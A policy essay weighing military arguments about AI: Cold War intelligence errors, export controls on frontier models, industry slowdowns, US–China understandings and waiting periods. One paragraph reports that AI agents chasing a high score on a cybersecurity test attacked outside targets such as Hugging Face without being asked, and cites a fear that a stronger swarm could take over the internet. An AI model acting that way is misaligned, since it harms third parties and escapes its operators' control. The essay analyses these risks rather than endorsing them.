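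In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, Frazier (2024) worries mainly about dependence on a few suppliers. The title comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex". Frazier compares the AI companies with Boeing, one of only three firms competing to launch national security satellites, whose financial troubles have become a problem for Congress. He recommends that the government buy from more companies and use only thoroughly vetted models, even if they are slightly less advanced. The Pentagon has since cleared eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks, which answers part of his concern. And in the Anthropic case, the government threatened the company with ruin, rather than the other way around.

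Critics also have interests, which is a reason to check their claims too. AI Now, for example, campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, and its case would be weaker if the military danger turned out to be large.

### The bomber and missile gaps

Eisenhower gave his warning in January 1961, after two scares in which Americans had overestimated Soviet forces. The first began in 1955, when Soviet bombers flew over Moscow in front of foreign observers. Some apparently circled back for a second pass, so the observers overcounted them. American estimates soon projected that the Soviet Union might have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. That summer American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the estimates implied, and the Soviet fleet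 eventually reached roughly 150.

The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by mid-1961. The Air Force expected 200, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) 150, and the Army and Navy 50. In September 1961 satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four.

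Many people gained from the error. The Air Force got more bombers and missiles, and companies such as Boeing built them. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who led hearings on the bomber gap, hoped to become president. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained for a while by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The boast later backfired, because the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

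Self-interest seems to have influenced the forecasts. The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for new missiles, gave the highest number, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. But even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high, so anyone who discounted the Air Force's figure and trusted its rivals would still have been badly wrong. The agencies corrected the mistake by photographing the launch sites, not by working out who was biased.

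Comparisons between American and Chinese AI models rest on better evidence than the missile forecasts did. Anyone can test a released Chinese model, and government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. The evidence about the PLA's use of AI is much more like the missile evidence of 1960, because analysts have to infer that use from what China could build and what PLA officers have asked for. The largest claims about AI are forecasts, as the missile estimates were, and people can easily mistake a forecast of what a rival could do by some future date for a description of what it is doing now.

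Exaggerated fears can still produce useful policy. The alarm over Sputnik led the federal government to create the agency now called DARPA and to fund science education. Both long outlasted the missile gap and would have been reasonable without it.

### Warnings that proved right

Those who take the military case seriously can point to the opposite error, underestimating a threat. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb until about 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In the 1930s Winston Churchill warned that Germany was building a large air force. He exaggerated some of the numbers, and British aircraft makers profited from rearmament, but Germany was preparing for war. The fighters and radar stations that Britain built before 1940 helped it survive that year. Dismissing the warning because of the profits or the bad figures would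 have been a disastrous mistake.

Similarly, Eric Schmidt founded the company that makes the Hornet, so he now profits from the kind of AI drone he warned about in 2021. But who owns the company does not change the losses the Hornet has inflicted on Russian convoys.

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic predicted dramatic advances in frontier models' cyber abilities within two to four years. Thirteen months later, its Mythos Preview model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Anthropic gained from both giving the warning and selling the model, but the institute that ran the test doesn't sell AI models.

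## Choosing a policy that fits the evidence

Anthropic was right in 2025 that frontier models would soon be much better at hacking, but a government that believed the warning still had to decide what to do. It could speed up its own laboratories, use the new models to repair its networks, keep the models from the public, or negotiate limits with China. These policies rely on different parts of the dual-use argument, so evidence for one may not support another.

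| Policy | Value | Transfer | Rivalry | Durability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up all AI development | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Adopt and test military AI | Needed | Not needed if good models are for sale | Some adversary has AI | Not needed | Not needed |
| Build defences | Needed for the attacker's AI | Helps in cyber defence | Some adversary has AI | Not needed | Not needed |
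| Restrict dangerous models | Needed | Needed | Rivals must lack an equal model | Long enough to make repairs | Waiting must be worth its price |
| Agree limits with rivals | Needed | Needed for limits on models | Rivals must be willing to stop too | Not needed | Racing must cost more than it gains |

### Speeding up all AI development

The Trump administration wants faster permits for data centers and fewer state rules, and OpenAI asked for similar measures in 2025. If such measures made American research 10% faster for a year, they would add 1.2 months to the American lead, or 0.6 months if Chinese companies recovered half of the gain through distillation. By comparison, halving an 18-month delay in fielding new models would gain the Pentagon nine months. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a small gain in speed could grow much larger, but skipping tests would also become more dangerous.

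An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of that danger. A swarm of the company's agents, trying to score well on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long supported acceleration, then said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

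Supporters of faster AI development could say in advance what result would change their minds. If the American lead had not grown two years after the rules were loosened, or if military units were still waiting just as long for new models, the policy would have failed on military grounds, even if it had also produced cheaper software or better medicines.

### Putting the effort into adoption and testing

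An army can adopt AI well without its country leading the world in AI, as Ukraine's has. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner came first in the opening phase of a Pentagon drone competition with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. They scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points more than the runner-up, with a drone that used a fibre-optic cable. Steckler, who favours faster adoption, says the result shows how allies can fill gaps in American industry.

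Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites. In May 2025 the Pentagon decided to save some of this money by cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80%. Two former directors of testing warned that the military could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

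Cutting tests does not always save time. Lockheed began testing the THAAD missile defence system in 1995, and after years of failures it told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused them. The military received the first system in 2008. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones fairly quickly under Replicator, but limited early testing had left them unprepared for Russian jamming.

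The best argument on the other side comes from Ukraine, which cut the time to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. That approach makes sense for a cheap drone with a pilot, because a failure usually costs a few hundred dollars and the unit notices it at once. But if an army discovers a fault in its targeting software after hitting a school, it cannot undo the strike.

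The Pentagon could approve cheap drones in weeks and spend much longer reviewing software that proposes targets. This policy would be failing if units got new tools sooner but did no better in exercises against an opponent who jams and deceives them.

### Building defences against drones and cyberattack

Defences are worth having even if the attacker's AI came from a third country or is a year out of date. They also suit countries that will never have a frontier laboratory. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists protecting and concealing facilities among the ways to avert an attack, because an enemy who expects to fail has less reason to attack.

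NATO forces have used Merops, an AI-powered system that sends small interceptors against drones, in a live-fire demonstration in Poland. Suppose an interceptor costs $10,000 and hits half the time. Stopping a $40,000 drone would then cost $20,000 on average, half the drone's price. But putting 20 interceptors at each of 100 sites would cost $20 million, and an attacker who sent 50 drones at one site, for $2 million, would lose only about ten to its interceptors. Defenders need to be able to move interceptors between sites, or to accept that some sites will have little protection.

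The American lead helps with cyber defence. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But somebody still has to install the repairs. If models found 1,000 serious flaws a month in critical systems and operators fixed 600, 4,800 known flaws would remain unrepaired after a year. A growing backlog would be a clear sign that a country needed more technicians, however much it spent on models.

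### Restricting the release of dangerous models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used the military value of AI as a reason to restrict access to American models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time.

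Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get Anthropic's models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Harvard Law Review describes the Commerce Department's order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

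In January, Hegseth cited the military value of commercial models as a reason to get the newest ones to the forces within 30 days. Lutnick later treated that value as a reason to order two of them off the market. Both positions can make sense, because a government may want its own forces to have a model but not want others to have it.

The public evidence for this order was thin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence the company had received as a way around one safeguard, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published nothing to show otherwise. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a letter asking for the factual basis of the military-intelligence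 finding. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

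A restriction like this works only if attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere and defenders use the extra time. Defenders had also lost access for most of the 19 days. The government did better on 26 June, when it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 before everyone else. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, even a well-designed restriction on a closed model gives defenders only about that long.

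Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win customers abroad. Companies also need to know the rules, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for new models.

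### One company slowing down

Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

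The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a small fraction of the American lead of about six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued.

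If the forecast is right, the delay gives society almost no extra time to prepare, but it also barely reduces the United States' lead. The six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to prevent a theft of its weights.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the waits continued as AI automated more of its own research, they would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A shorter wait achieves more here because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which models speed up research.

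One company's decision to slow down has limited effect if its competitors don't slow down too. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry after earlier slowdowns. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Their reason was that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, as in the race model.

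### Agreeing limits with rivals

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a much narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

Russian forces reportedly launched six drones that chose their own targets. That attack would break Bessent's first rule because nobody approved the individual strikes, but it might well satisfy the second because a person must have decided to launch the drones. The first rule would also change American policy, which does not require a human in the loop. The second would allow nearly everything that armed forces do today.

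In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until the two countries publish a common text that defines "involved" and "major", neither can show that the other has broken the understanding. The hotline for AI incidents that the White House arranged with China in September may be more useful, because officials can use it in a crisis without first agreeing on definitions.

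Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the countries will now miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's end-of-2026 deadline for binding rules.

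Most countries at the talks wanted to negotiate a treaty, and seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about 2:00, the draft still required countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft required countries only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed.

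The talks will continue until 2028, but Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules there. Supporters of such rules could write a treaty elsewhere, as countries did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not cover some of the armies most likely to use those weapons.

Even willing governments would struggle to check each other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can tell permitted drones from banned ones if their operators can switch off human approval in the software after the inspectors leave.

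In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors would need to see a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. But armed forces already use commercial models such as Claude, and a country that wanted to cheat could run its military software on civilian machines.

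It may be easier to check what laboratories do. Amodei wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. This could work well within the United States, but neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to welcome the other's evaluators into its laboratories. Governments could instead count chips and measure the electricity that data centers use, although better algorithms would let a laboratory do more with the same chips. To test these checks, two governments could agree that one will hide a training run and the other's inspectors will try to find it.

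Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on such an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so only a deal with China can provide enough time. He would pause AI research now to show Beijing that Washington is serious. If negotiations failed and China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

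### One policy claim, tested five ways

Amodei has also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An opponent could argue that Congress should reject even the 60-day version because it would give China a military advantage.

The value claim holds best for cyber operations, and the evidence for drones and planning is much weaker.

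The waiting period would restrict AI research but not military use, which is a problem for the claim about transfer. The NSA could start using a new model on the day it was ready. The armed forces would lose out only later, when the next models were delayed.

The first half of the rivalry claim holds, since Chinese companies would be free to keep working during those 60 days. But if they depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the United States would lose less than 60 days of its lead.

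The opponent's best evidence is about how long a lead would last. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. If China did not slow down at all, the 126-day delay, about four months, would cut a six-month lead to two months and eliminate a four-month lead. The Pentagon could make up four months by cutting its own delay in fielding models from 18 months to 14, but that would not help if the first country to build superintelligence could use it within weeks.

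This estimate assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If it does not, keeping a new model out of research for 60 days slows progress very little. The military objection is therefore serious only if AI rapidly improves itself, which is also when the danger of losing control of it is greatest.

The argument against a waiting period fails because opponents would have to show that four months of lead are worth more than four months of work on alignment and security, and nobody has measured the value of either. Supporters have the same difficulty, since Amodei himself wrote of needing "an extra year or two". A reasonable compromise would be to start with a 60-day wait and let an agency shorten it if a Chinese model came within, say, three months of the American frontier.
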